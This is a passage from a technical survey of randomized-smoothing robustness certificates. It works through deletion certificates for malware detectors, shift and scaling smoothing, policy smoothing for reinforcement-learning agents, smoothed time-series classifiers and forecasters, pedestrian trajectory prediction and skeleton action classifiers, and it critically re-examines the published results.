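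Masking and substitution keep every item in its position. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, all later bytes shift by one position, and nearly all of them count as changed under a certificate based on position-by-position comparison. Huang and colleagues avoid this by deleting each item independently with probability p and giving the base classifier the shortened sequence.

Deletion alone certifies all three kinds of edit. Let μ be the vote share of the leading class and r the number of edits:

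- If the attacker substitutes r items, the program deletes all of them with probability pʳ, and what remains is a copy of the original. So Δ = 1 − pʳ, and the class keeps at least μ − 1 + pʳ.
- If the attacker inserts r items, the program removes all of them with probability pʳ. The class keeps at least pʳμ.
- If the attacker deletes r items, the program would have deleted the same ones from the original with probability pʳ. The class keeps at least 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ.

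For p = 0.7 and one substitution, the first bound again requires a vote share above 80%, as in the 10-item masking example. The usual proof, which finds the worst possible base classifier, is intractable here because the same short sequence can arise from a file in many ways. Huang and colleagues instead match the copies through the longest subsequence that the original and altered files share. The resulting bound may be smaller than the true radius, but it is valid. For a mixture of edits, substitutions are the worst case, and the certified edit distance is

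r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.9, the certificate covers up to 101 edits of any kind, 117 if the attacker can only insert, and 321 if the attacker can only delete.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where attackers add or rewrite bytes until a harmful program passes as harmless. On Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, the unprotected detector had a clean accuracy of 98.9%. The last column below is calculated using the formula with μ = 1.

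| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified edit distance | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At least half of the files receive almost the largest radius the deletion rate allows because the detector is so consistent. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes is 91%. Certification takes roughly 1,000 model runs, but each needs less compute than usual because deletion shortens the sequences. On a second dataset, VTFeed, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered clean accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%, so the small loss on Sleipnir2 does not carry over to all data.

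A distance of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the test, but it can still matter because 83% of the matches found by a widely used set of malware rules depend on fewer than 128 bytes. The defender can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, so that rewriting one instruction counts as a single edit, however many bytes it contains. Requiring more evidence for a "harmless" verdict increased the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

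Huang and colleagues also ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. The smoothed detector had the lowest attack success rate for four of them. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary between inputs. The proof must then account for edits that also change the rate, as with a varying σ.

### Shifts, scales and speeds

Some attacks alter every reading in a way that a single number describes, such as how far a series moves in time. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, add noise to that number rather than to the readings. For each vote, the program shifts the series by a random number of steps, drawn from a normal distribution and rounded.

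Two successive time shifts add up to a single shift, so if an attacker shifts the series by *a* steps, the random shifts are centred on *a* instead of zero and are otherwise unchanged. The Gaussian proof then applies in one dimension instead of 300, and the prediction cannot change for any shift smaller than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 10 steps and pA = 0.95, the certificate covers shifts of up to 16 steps in either direction, whereas ordinary Gaussian smoothing could not certify even a one-step shift of the wave above.

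The additive rule fails at the ends of a sequence, where a shifted window loses readings that shifting back does not restore. Li and colleagues fill the gap in an image by reflecting its edge. They also note that the number of whole-pixel shifts is finite, so a defender can test them all. For a time series shifted by up to 20 steps in either direction, this takes 41 model runs and leaves no statistical error.

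Multiplying all readings by a factor is also additive if the factor is written as eᵏ, because applying two factors in a row adds their exponents. Many time-series classifiers do not need a certificate for this scaling, since z-normalisation removes any change of scale or level. The best noise depends on the transformation. Blurring can only increase, so Li and colleagues use exponential noise, which is never negative, and it certifies more than Gaussian noise of the same variance.

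Resizing an image or changing the speed of a recording is harder because the program must estimate values between the measured ones. Slowing a series by 10% twice gives slightly different readings from slowing it by 21% once. Li and colleagues handle such transformations in four steps:

1. Choose closely spaced values across the range the attacker may use, such as 500 sizes between 70% and 130%.
2. Transform the input to each of these sizes, smooth each version with ordinary Gaussian noise, and compute its ℓ2 radius.
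3. Calculate the largest ℓ2 distance from any size in the range to the nearest chosen one. A limit on how fast this distance can grow covers the sizes in between.
4. If the distance is below the smallest radius and all versions get the same class, the certificate holds for the whole range.

The results on 500 ImageNet photographs vary widely between transformations. Undefended, the network had a clean accuracy of 74.4%.

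| Attack | Certified accuracy, smoothed | Accuracy under attack, smoothed | Accuracy under attack, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Brightness and contrast changed by up to 40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Size changed by up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing helps a great deal against changes in brightness and contrast. But the undefended network did better than the smoothed one under the same size-changing attacks, so obtaining the certificate in the last row reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

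An attacker may also combine a transformation with small changes to individual pixels. Li and colleagues' method can certify against this combination if the pixel changes are small. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 58.8% for size changes of up to 30%, and fell to 51.2% when the attacker could also change brightness by up to 30% and add any perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.05.

### Attackers who react to earlier responses

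The proofs above compare two fixed inputs, but in a live system the attacker may tamper with one observation, watch the response, and then decide how to tamper with the next. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. In their method, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before it acts.

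The standard proof fails because the attacker's later changes can depend on earlier noise. With two observations, for example, the attacker can use the agent's first action to guess whether noise pushed the first observation up or down, and choose the second change accordingly. This changes the shape of the joint distribution of the two noisy observations instead of only shifting its centre, so the worst base classifier need not have a flat boundary.

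Kumar and colleagues nevertheless recover the same bound. Let p be the probability that the agent reaches a given total reward without an attack, and let B limit the ℓ2 length of all the attacker's changes together. Under any attack, the probability is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because some deterministic strategy does at least as much damage. It then works backwards from the attacker's last two changes, when the earlier observations and the remaining budget are already fixed. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the worst possible damage depends only on the combined length of those two changes. An attacker who uses the whole remaining budget on the earlier change therefore does just as well in the worst case. Repeating this step moves the entire budget to the first observation, where the attacker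 has nothing to react to yet and the ordinary proof applies.

If an agent wins 95% of games and B = σ, it still wins at least 74% under attack. The guarantee covers the total reward, but individual actions can change. In the game Pong, for instance, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away. During play, the agent needs only one noisy observation per step. The defender estimates p beforehand by replaying the game 10,000 times.

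The smoothed agent's certified average reward was higher than an undefended agent's reward under an actual attack, both in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, and in a version of Pong that ends after one goal, usually about 100 steps. The certificate became useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has scored 21 goals. The budget an attacker needs grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent tolerates no more noise than in the one-goal version. The bound also assumes that one change can spoil all future rewards, whereas each round of Pong starts almost afresh.

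An attack adapted from SmoothAdv, using 128 noise draws, did far less damage than the certificate allows. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the bound was loose or because the attack was weak. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed bounding the average reward directly by optimisation.

The theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome, so it could also cover whether a monitor raises an alarm at some point during a recording. The attacker's budget must then cover the whole recording. Changes of 5 mm to every coordinate of one skeleton add up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.335 m over 60 frames, but to 14 m over an hour at 30 frames a second. Certifying against the hour-long attack would require noise of at least 3.7 m, even with 100,000 unanimous runs. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the attacker changes each frame only once,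 when it arrives. A monitor with overlapping windows would have to keep the same noise on a frame for as long as it uses the frame.

### Altered frames, joints, speeds and bones

For motion data, masking is suited to defending against an attacker who replaces a few whole frames. If the program keeps 6 of 60 frames in each masked copy and the attacker replaces 3, a copy contains none of the replaced frames with probability 0.72, so the right action needs more than 78% of the votes. The certificate can cover at most 6 replaced frames, which requires more than 98% of the votes. The program may interpolate between the kept frames to fill the gaps before classifying a copy. This does not affect the guarantee because it is a fixed repair of the kind that Khilji and colleagues allow.

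The program can mask joints in the same way, hiding each chosen joint for the whole clip. This would cover joints that the camera has lost or misplaced as well as those an attacker has moved. With 3 of 25 joints kept, the certificate covers up to 4 joints. The posture attack by Cao and colleagues replaces the lower body, which has 8 joints in the NTU skeleton. Even with two joints kept, more than half of the copies would contain at least one of those 8, so a certificate against this attack would require keeping only one. The classifier would then have to recognise drinking from a single random joint in over 82% of copies, which is hardly possible if most joints barely move.

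Deletion suits a change of speed that repeats or drops frames. Slowing a 60-frame clip by 10% in this way inserts 6 frames. If the program deletes 90% of the frames, the right action needs more than 94% of the votes. The high deletion rates used for malware are impractical here, because at 99.5% about three quarters of the copies would contain no frames. Deletion also fails if the attacker interpolates, since nearly every frame then changes slightly and counts as an edit. Smoothing over a range of speeds, as in *TSS*, would work better in that case.

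Changes to bone lengths look more promising. Suppose the attacker keeps the direction of every bone and multiplies its length by eᵏ, with a separate k for each of the 24 bones. The exponents add when such changes are combined, so the defender can add Gaussian noise to them. If each length can change by up to 1% for the whole clip, the ℓ2 norm of the 24 exponents is at most about 0.049. With 1,000 unanimous votes, noise with σ = 0.02, or about 2% of each bone's length, is enough to certify against this attack. If the attacker can choose new lengths in every frame, the noise needed rises to about 15%. In both cases the certificate covers no other movement of the joints.

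These figures are calculations, and no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested masking, deletion or transformation certificates on skeleton classifiers. *QCLR* (2026) defends skeleton classifiers by quantization, which rounds values to a limited set. The closest certificates for human movement are for pedestrian paths. *TrajRS* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the input of a model that forecasts these paths, and certifies that a forecast stays within a safe distance of the true path. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) examines smoothing for the same kind of task. These forecasts treat a person as one moving point, so they involve no joints or bones.

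*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) is the closest result for changes of timing. It certifies anomaly detectors in terms of dynamic time warping, a distance that can match one reading to several neighbouring readings in the other series before adding up the differences. The shifted wave at the start of this section is very close to the original by this measure, because only the readings at the two ends lack an exact match.

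## Smoothed time-series classifiers and forecasters

In 2024, Dong and colleagues tested ordinary Gaussian smoothing on six datasets from the UCR archive. CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ contain hand signals, ChlorineConcentration contains sensor readings, and CBF and SyntheticControl contain simulated series. They trained a convolutional network (InceptionTime), a partly recurrent one (LSTM-FCN) and one that uses attention to give some parts of the input more weight than others (MACNN). They trained each network at five noise levels (σ) from 0.1 to 1.6. At σ = 1.6, the noise is stronger than the signal in z-normalised data. They certified every test series with 1,000 noisy copies.

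The results for a single InceptionTime network differ greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, σ = 0.1 | Accuracy, σ = 1.6 | Average radius, σ = 0.1 | Average radius, σ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 3 | 82.1% | 54.8% | 0.144 | 3.228 |
| SyntheticControl | 6 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.247 | 1.182 |
| CBF | 3 | 99.9% | 93.1% | 0.248 | 2.051 |
| CricketX | 12 | 82.3% | 78.5% | 0.230 | 2.078 |
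| CricketY | 12 | 82.6% | 77.4% | 0.226 | 1.562 |
| CricketZ | 12 | 83.1% | 79.2% | 0.237 | 1.983 |

On CricketX, increasing the noise sixteenfold lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. A hand signal probably affects many neighbouring readings, so the network can average out much of the noise. More noise does not always give a larger radius. On SyntheticControl, the average radius fell from 1.245 at σ = 0.8 to 1.182 at σ = 1.6, although accuracy hardly changed. The network still gave the right class most often, but by a smaller majority.

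### A large radius from a classifier that ignores its input

ChlorineConcentration has the lowest accuracy at σ = 1.6 and by far the largest average radius. A classifier that always returns the same class would produce this pattern. It would correctly classify only the series in that class, and its radius would be limited only by the number of votes, because no attack could change its answer.

The paper does not give the share of the largest class, but the other results support the same conclusion. Dong and colleagues tested twelve smoothed classifiers on this dataset at σ = 1.6, using three architectures, each alone and in three kinds of ensemble. All twelve were between 53.7% and 55.1% accurate. Such different classifiers would be unlikely to have such similar accuracy if they were still using detail in the series. Most likely they nearly always return the most common class, in which case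 the radius of 3.228 is weak evidence of protection. CricketX is different, because a classifier that ignored its input could not reach 78.5% on twelve classes of similar size.

The paper's method of averaging the radii makes the problem worse. The usual definition assigns a radius of zero to each misclassified input. With 1,000 votes and σ = 1.6, no radius can exceed 3.94, so an accuracy of 54.8% would limit the average to 2.16. Since the reported average is 3.228, the paper must either exclude misclassified inputs or include their nonzero radii. If it excludes them, the usual definition would give about 1.77 for ChlorineConcentration and 1.63 for CricketX.

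The radii also look slightly too large. The average of 0.248 for CBF at σ = 0.1 exceeds 0.246, the maximum that can be certified from 1,000 unanimous votes with an error probability of 0.001. The paper uses the older Rényi bound, which would give only about 0.20. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than as guarantees.

### Several masks for one network

Averaging the scores of several networks usually makes a classifier more stable, but training five networks takes five times as long as training one. Dong and colleagues instead train one network on noisy series with a random tenth of the readings set to zero. For prediction, they draw five such masks once and apply the same five to every noisy copy of the input. The class with the highest average score across the masks gets that copy's vote.

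Averaging increases pA by making the scores vary less. Let the margin be the score of class A minus that of its rival. If the margin is roughly normal across noisy copies, with mean μ and standard deviation s, then A wins a share

pA = Φ(μ/s)

of the votes. Averaging m outputs whose pairwise correlation is ζ multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m. For example, if μ = s, A gets 84% of the votes and the certified radius is σ. Five masks with a correlation of 0.5 reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, which raises pA to 90% and the radius to 1.29σ. The gain is limited because the variance can never fall below ζ times its original value. In the experiments, it levelled off at five to ten masks. Averaging also makes errors more stable: if A is the right class but μ is negative, A gets even fewer votes.

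Dong and colleagues fix the masks so that the same input always gives the same scores, because they believe the proof requires it. This is stricter than necessary, since the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues allows a randomized base classifier. They could therefore draw new masks independently for each noisy copy. They could not use one fixed set of masks for the original series and another for the attacked series, because the two inputs would then go to different base classifiers.

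Whether masking helps depends on the dataset. On CricketX at σ = 0.4, masking scattered readings raised InceptionTime's average radius from 0.814 to 0.862 and its accuracy from 83.1% to 84.4%, about the same results as using five separate networks. On SyntheticControl, whose series have only 60 readings, the same masks cut accuracy at σ = 1.6 from 98.7% to 45.0%, while masking continuous stretches cut it to 65.7%.

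Masks also reduced the accuracy of LSTM-FCN on CricketX at σ = 0.1, from 72.8% to 68.5% with scattered gaps and 70.5% with continuous ones. Dong and colleagues explain that a single missing value can distort everything after it in a recurrent network, whereas a convolution can rely on the neighbouring readings. This is plausible, but LSTM-FCN also has a convolutional branch, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. The network has no flag to distinguish hidden readings from real zeros.

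The masks save training time but not certification time, since 1,000 noisy copies with five masks take 5,000 model runs. Using those runs as separate votes for an unmasked network would raise the largest possible radius from 2.46σ to about 3.0σ. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (Franco, Kempkes and colleagues, 2024) proposes a quantum algorithm that would need about the square root of the usual number of samples, but tests it in simulation, on series reduced to ten bits each.

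### Attacks on the smoothed classifiers

Dong and colleagues also attacked classifiers smoothed with σ = 0.4, using PGD with a limit on ℓ2 distance. The attack success rates were:

| Dataset and distance | Undefended | One smoothed network | Five networks | Scattered masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| ChlorineConcentration, 1.0 | 100% | 96% | 93% | 84% | 87% |
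| CricketX, 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| CricketX, 1.0 | 67% | 32% | 25% | 33% | 39% |

A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over the 166 readings of a ChlorineConcentration series, changes each reading by only 0.02 standard deviations. Attacks at this distance succeeded against the undefended network almost every time, so the differences between the classes must be very small. Noise with σ = 0.4 hides such differences, which explains the smoothed network's accuracy of only 59.5%.

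The masks seem to help a lot on this dataset at the shorter distance, but part of the improvement may be misleading. The network with scattered masks had an accuracy of 58.5%, not far above the roughly 54% to 55% that all the classifiers reach under heavy noise. If it had begun to favour the most common class, attacks would fail more often even if the network had learned nothing about chlorine. On CricketX, where the classifiers clearly use their input, masks gave no advantage over a single smoothed network at distance 1.0.

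The paper does not say whether the attack averaged gradients over the noise, or even whether each step used the smoothed classifier. This hardly matters for ChlorineConcentration at distance 1.0, where a better attack could raise the 96% success rate by at most four points. On CricketX, however, an adaptive attack could succeed much more often than the reported 32%.

### Certificates when the output is a number

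A forecaster returns a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and almost any change to its input shifts that number a little. A certificate therefore gives two limits and guarantees that the forecast stays between them for every input change smaller than R. The true value may still fall outside these limits.

One way to obtain such limits is to forecast from many noisy copies and return the median. For any value v, "the forecast is below v" is a yes-or-no outcome, so the inequality from the classification proof applies to it. Suppose that 31% of noisy copies give a forecast below v. An input change of length σ/2 can raise this share to at most 50%, so the median cannot fall below v. In general, the smoothed forecast stays between two percentiles of the original noisy forecasts:

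q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ forecast ≤ q(Φ(R/σ))

where q(p) is the value below which a share p of the noisy forecasts lies. For R = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

Returning the mean instead of the median requires fixed limits on the forecaster's output. If the output always lies between 0 and 10 and its mean is 5, the same input change can move the mean anywhere between 3.1 and 6.9. The proof has to allow for a forecaster that returns only 0 or 10, even if all the noisy forecasts were close to 5. The median's guaranteed range would be narrow in that case, because it depends on the forecasts themselves.

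*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on forecasts of pedestrians' paths, and the median gave considerably narrower limits. Each forecaster predicted twelve positions from the previous nine. The certificates covered input changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 metres, or about 3 cm per position if the attacker moves all nine equally.

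| Forecaster | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Worst case within the limits | Collisions predicted | Collisions possible within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces the forecasters' accuracy only slightly, but the guarantee is weak for a vehicle that has to decide whether to brake. The certified region contains another pedestrian in about half the cases, although the smoothed forecasters predict a collision in only about a tenth. The most accurate forecaster, EqMotion, also has the largest worst-case error.

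A Wiener filter, a standard method for removing noise from signals, improved the trade-off considerably. At a final error of 1.2 m, it narrowed the limits from 1.20 to 0.78 m on either side of EqMotion's forecast. It needs no training data, so it suits small motion datasets. Increasing σ also narrows the limits, but reduces accuracy. As Bahari and colleagues note, infinite noise would give the narrowest possible limits, because the forecast would be the same for every input. This is the forecasting version of the problem seen on ChlorineConcentration.

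The reported limits are estimates rather than strict certificates. Bahari and colleagues used 100 noisy copies, and their published procedure takes the percentiles directly from that sample without allowing for sampling error. With σ = 0.16, the upper limit is the 73rd percentile. For 99.9% confidence that this limit is not too low, it would have to be set at about the 87th of the 100 sorted forecasts, which would widen the region. Processing 100 copies took less than 0.1 seconds on a graphics card from 2020, so a larger sample seems practical.

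### Safe paths and attacked vehicles

*TrajRS* counts a forecast as safe if it stays within the safety distance of the true path. Each forecast is therefore either safe or unsafe, and the ordinary radius formula applies if more than half of the noisy copies give a safe forecast. The true path is unknown while the pedestrian is still walking, so the certificate can be used to measure a forecaster's robustness on recorded data but not to warn a vehicle in traffic. The limits from median smoothing can be used for such warnings, as long as the forecaster returns a single path.

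Many forecasters return several possible paths, and the strength of the guarantee depends on which of them must be safe. The main test in *TrajRS* scores only the best of 20 paths. With σ = 1.0 m, smoothing increased the average error of this best path from 0.21 to 0.59 m for the forecaster MemoNet but reduced it from 0.27 to 0.21 m for MID. The improvement probably comes from grouping similar forecasts, which removes outliers.

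A stricter test requires nearly all the paths to be safe. For one pedestrian and a safety distance of 2 m, two of the four forecasters got no certificate. At 5 m all four got one, with radii from 0.56 to 0.73 m. Each radius is the largest combined change to the tracks of everyone in the scene that the certificate covers. If an attacker alters four people's tracks equally, it covers a change of up to half the radius for each person.

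The experiments in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* concern vehicles and provide no certificates. They average the forecasts from 20 noisy copies, with noise either on the vehicle's positions or on its control inputs, such as acceleration. The second kind produces paths that a car could actually drive. For a car entering a roundabout, an attack that could shift its past positions by up to 0.25 m raised the average error of one forecaster, Trajectron++, from 0.12 to 4.99 m. Results for the smoothed versions varied widely:

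| Noise | Trained with noise | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.12 m | 4.99 m |
| Positions, σ = 0.25 m | no | 0.34 m | 1.41 m |
| Positions, σ = 0.25 m | yes | 0.30 m | 1.17 m |
| Controls, comparable to σ = 0.25 m | yes | 0.38 m | 0.49 m |
| Controls, comparable to σ = 1 m | no | 0.79 m | 10.60 m |

The best version cut the error under attack by nine tenths but tripled the error when there was no attack. The last row shows that smoothing can make forecasts worse when the forecaster has never trained on such noise. The paper does not say whether the researchers recomputed the attacks for each smoothed forecaster, so an adaptive attack might cause larger errors.

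### Forecasts that are distributions

Businesses often want a range of likely values rather than a single forecast, for example to decide how much stock to hold. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) smoothed forecasters that return a probability distribution. They use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far an attack moves this distribution. Here, that distance is the average gap between matching percentiles of the forecasts with and without the attack. If an attack raises every percentile of a sales forecast by 5 units, the distance is 5.

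Their main theorem limits this distance for very small input changes:

distance / ‖δ‖ ≤ (1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

where G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r, and φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is itself normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is s/σ. With s = 20 units and σ = 0.5, for example, an input change of length 0.01 can shift the forecast by about 0.4 units. The more uncertain the forecast, the weaker the guarantee.

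Yoon and colleagues tested the method on DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, with data such as exchange rates and road traffic. Smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks, but sometimes increased it slightly under weak ones. Training with noise helped more at all attack strengths, and combining it with smoothing sometimes worked best. They also examined a threat specific to forecasting, in which the newest observation is false, with a value between a tenth and ten times the true one. Against this threat, they added noise only to the new observation and to later forecasts that feed back into the model. In many cases, this kept the forecasts closer to the earlier forecasts when the false value was extreme.

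An attacker may also leave the target series alone. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, give the example of someone who wants to distort the forecast for one stock and does so by trading in others. They prove that, for an input change δ of any size, the probability that the smoothed forecasts for all d series lie below given values changes by at most

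√d · ‖δ‖/σ

The published limit is much weaker than it needs to be. The half-space argument limits the change in the probability of any outcome to 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1, which does not depend on d. For ten series and a perturbation δ of length 0.1σ, the published limit is 0.32 and the half-space limit is 0.04.

In their experiments, smoothing itself added almost nothing. The table gives the forecasting loss, where lower is better, with no attack and with an attack that could alter all the series except the targets:

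| Defence | Traffic, no attack | Traffic, attacked | Electricity, no attack | Electricity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.228 | 0.464 | 0.285 | 0.828 |
| Training with noise | 0.157 | 0.406 | 0.229 | 0.841 |
| Training with noise, then smoothing | 0.153 | 0.424 | 0.218 | 0.833 |
| Adversarial training | 0.184 | 0.197 | 0.215 | 0.750 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that smoothing is more robust than training with noise alone, but these figures do not support that. Most of the improvement without an attack comes from training with noise, and smoothing adds little protection under attack. Adversarial training, which provides no certificate, did far better on the traffic data.

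Both groups also make the noise proportional to each reading, which raises the problem described earlier for a σ that varies between inputs. Their measured errors are still valid, but the theorems do not apply directly to forecasters smoothed in this way.

### Certificates for other distances

In 2022, Belkhouja and Doppa combined smoothing with statistical features of a time series. Dong and colleagues describe this as protection outside the usual ℓp distances, such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Limiting changes to features allows very different attacks from limiting changes to individual readings. For example, reversing a series leaves its mean and standard deviation unchanged but may move it far in ℓ2 distance. The choice of features therefore determines whether such a certificate covers realistic attacks.

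The Wasserstein distance can also compare the input series themselves. It treats the readings as amounts of material spread over time and measures the cost of moving one series into the shape of the other:

W(u, v) = Σᵢ | Σ_{j ≤ i} (uⱼ − vⱼ) |

Moving the peak in (0, 1, 0, 0) one step to the right gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 and moving it two steps gives 2, whereas the ℓ2 distance is 1.41 in both cases. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) adapts PGD to the Wasserstein distance. After each step, the attack limits the change to any single reading and then pulls the series back within the permitted Wasserstein distance. On three sets of heart recordings, its highest success rates were 62%, 74% and 100%.

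They tested a matching defence, Wasserstein smoothing, which Levine and Feizi had developed for images. It adds noise to the amounts that move between positions instead of to the readings. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. For two classes, the certified Wasserstein radius is

ζ = σ/(2√2) · ln( pA/(1 − pA) )

Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies. If all 100 votes agree, the lower bound on pA is 0.933 at the usual error probability, so the radius is at most 0.009. A radius of 0.05 would require fewer than one wrong vote in a million, which 100 copies cannot establish. The paper plots certified accuracy for radii beyond 0.1, but it applies the condition to the average score and mentions no correction for sampling error.

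The defence also did poorly in practice. With σ = 0.1, it correctly classified some of the series that had fooled the undefended classifiers, but few of those changed by a Wasserstein distance above 0.06. When the attack could change single readings by up to 0.2, the defence correctly classified very few series at any Wasserstein distance. These attacks targeted the undefended classifiers, so an attack that took the noise into account would probably succeed more often.

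## Smoothing a skeleton classifier: method and certified results

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues were apparently the first to apply randomized smoothing to skeleton classifiers. They designed an attack, a defence that adds noise to a recording and then filters it over time, and a procedure for certifying the result. They tested two networks, HCN and 2s-AGCN, on the NTU60 dataset. HCN is a convolutional network that uses joint positions and their changes from frame to frame. 2s-AGCN is a graph network that learns which joints to link, so it can connect the hand to the face in actions such as face wiping.

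### An attack that respects the body

The attack has to keep bone lengths, joint angles and joint speeds within the limits described earlier. PGD keeps a reading within its limit by clipping it, but clipping the position of one joint changes the length of every bone attached to it. Zheng and colleagues therefore measure how far a motion exceeds each limit and add the excess to the quantity that the attack minimises. For a bone of length B that the attack changes to B′, the excess is

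max( |B′ − B|/B − ε_L, 0 )

where ε_L is the permitted change. The attack minimises the lead of the right class over the others, plus a weighted sum of all the excesses and β/2 times the sum of their squares. As long as the motion breaks a limit, the algorithm keeps raising the weight on that limit. It settles after about 200 steps. A larger β enforces the limits more strictly but makes the attack succeed less often.

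With β = 1, every untargeted attack succeeded against both undefended networks, as did at least 99.7% of targeted attacks. The untargeted attacks changed bone lengths by less than 2% on average and joint angles by less than 6 degrees. These are their average ℓ2 distances:

| Network and test | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| HCN, cross-view | 0.330 | 0.630 |
| HCN, cross-subject | 0.290 | 0.674 |
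| 2s-AGCN, cross-view | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| 2s-AGCN, cross-subject | 0.496 | 0.615 |

If the coordinates are in metres and a clip has 60 frames of one person, a distance of 0.33 amounts to about 5 mm per coordinate.

An older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which mainly tries to keep the ℓ2 distance small, fooled HCN at a distance of 0.278 in the cross-view test and 0.244 in the cross-subject test. But it changed bone lengths by more than 4% and the kinetic energy of the motion by 10% to 13%. An attacker who keeps the body plausible therefore seems to need some extra distance, which slightly helps a defender whose certificate is an ℓ2 radius.

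### Noise, a filter and an average

The defence classifies a recording in four steps:

1. Make 50 copies of the recording and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 or 0.02 to every coordinate.
2. Smooth each copy over time. The filter replaces each coordinate with a weighted average of its values in 5 or 7 neighbouring frames, with the most weight on the middle frame.
3. Run the network on each filtered copy and record its raw score for every class.
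4. Average the scores over the 50 copies and return the class with the highest average.

The filter averages out much of the noise before the network sees the data, so the defence can be used with networks that have never trained on noise. Zheng and colleagues think image researchers rarely use such a filter because a single photograph has no neighbouring frames to average.

Certificates remain valid with the filter because the program applies the same weights to every noisy copy. The filter therefore counts as part of the base classifier in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, like the fixed repairs described earlier. The radius still refers to changes in the original recording, before noise and filtering.

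### What the filter removes

The weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, each divided by 16, are a common approximation to a five-frame Gaussian filter. For the trembling hand described earlier, which alternates between one centimetre forward and one centimetre back, the filtered displacement is (1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1)/16 = 0, so the tremble disappears. If the attack instead holds the hand one centimetre forward throughout the clip, the filtered displacement is (1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1)/16 = 1, and the filter has no effect. The next table gives the share of other perturbations that remains, with the weights 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1, divided by 64, for the seven-frame filter:

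| Perturbation | Remaining after 5-frame filter | Remaining after 7-frame filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates every frame | 0% | 0% |
| Repeats every 4 frames | 25% | 13% |
| Repeats every 10 frames | 82% | 74% |
| Repeats every 30 frames | 98% | 97% |
| Constant shift | 100% | 100% |
| Independent random noise | 52% | 47% |

At 30 frames a second, a sway that repeats once a second passes through almost unchanged. This attack limits changes in joint speed, so it should tend to produce slow perturbations like this rather than trembling, which requires large changes in speed.

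The filter also weakens real movement. Clapping three times a second repeats every 10 frames, and the filter removes about a fifth of its amplitude. The loss is greater if the program first samples a fixed number of frames. If the program reduces a three-second clip from 90 frames to 30, the filter's five frames cover about half a second, long enough to blur much of a kick.

Bahari and colleagues compared three other filters on pedestrian paths with a noise level of 0.40. A Wiener filter reduced the noise to 0.26, a moving average to 0.29 and a fitted fourth-degree polynomial to 0.36. Consecutive positions in those paths are 0.4 seconds apart, so they differ more than consecutive skeleton frames do.

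Zheng and colleagues report that their filter does not improve the certified results. The filter weakens the noise and the attack equally. For example, if it reduces an attack's sway that repeats every 10 frames to 82% of its original size, it reduces the matching part of the noise by the same proportion. The certificate depends on the ratio between the two, which stays the same. A filter can still enlarge the radius by making the network's predictions more consistent, as the Wiener filter did for pedestrian forecasts. But a network trained on noisy recordings can learn to average neighbouring frames itself, which leaves little for the filter to add.

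### About half the clips certified at distance 0.5

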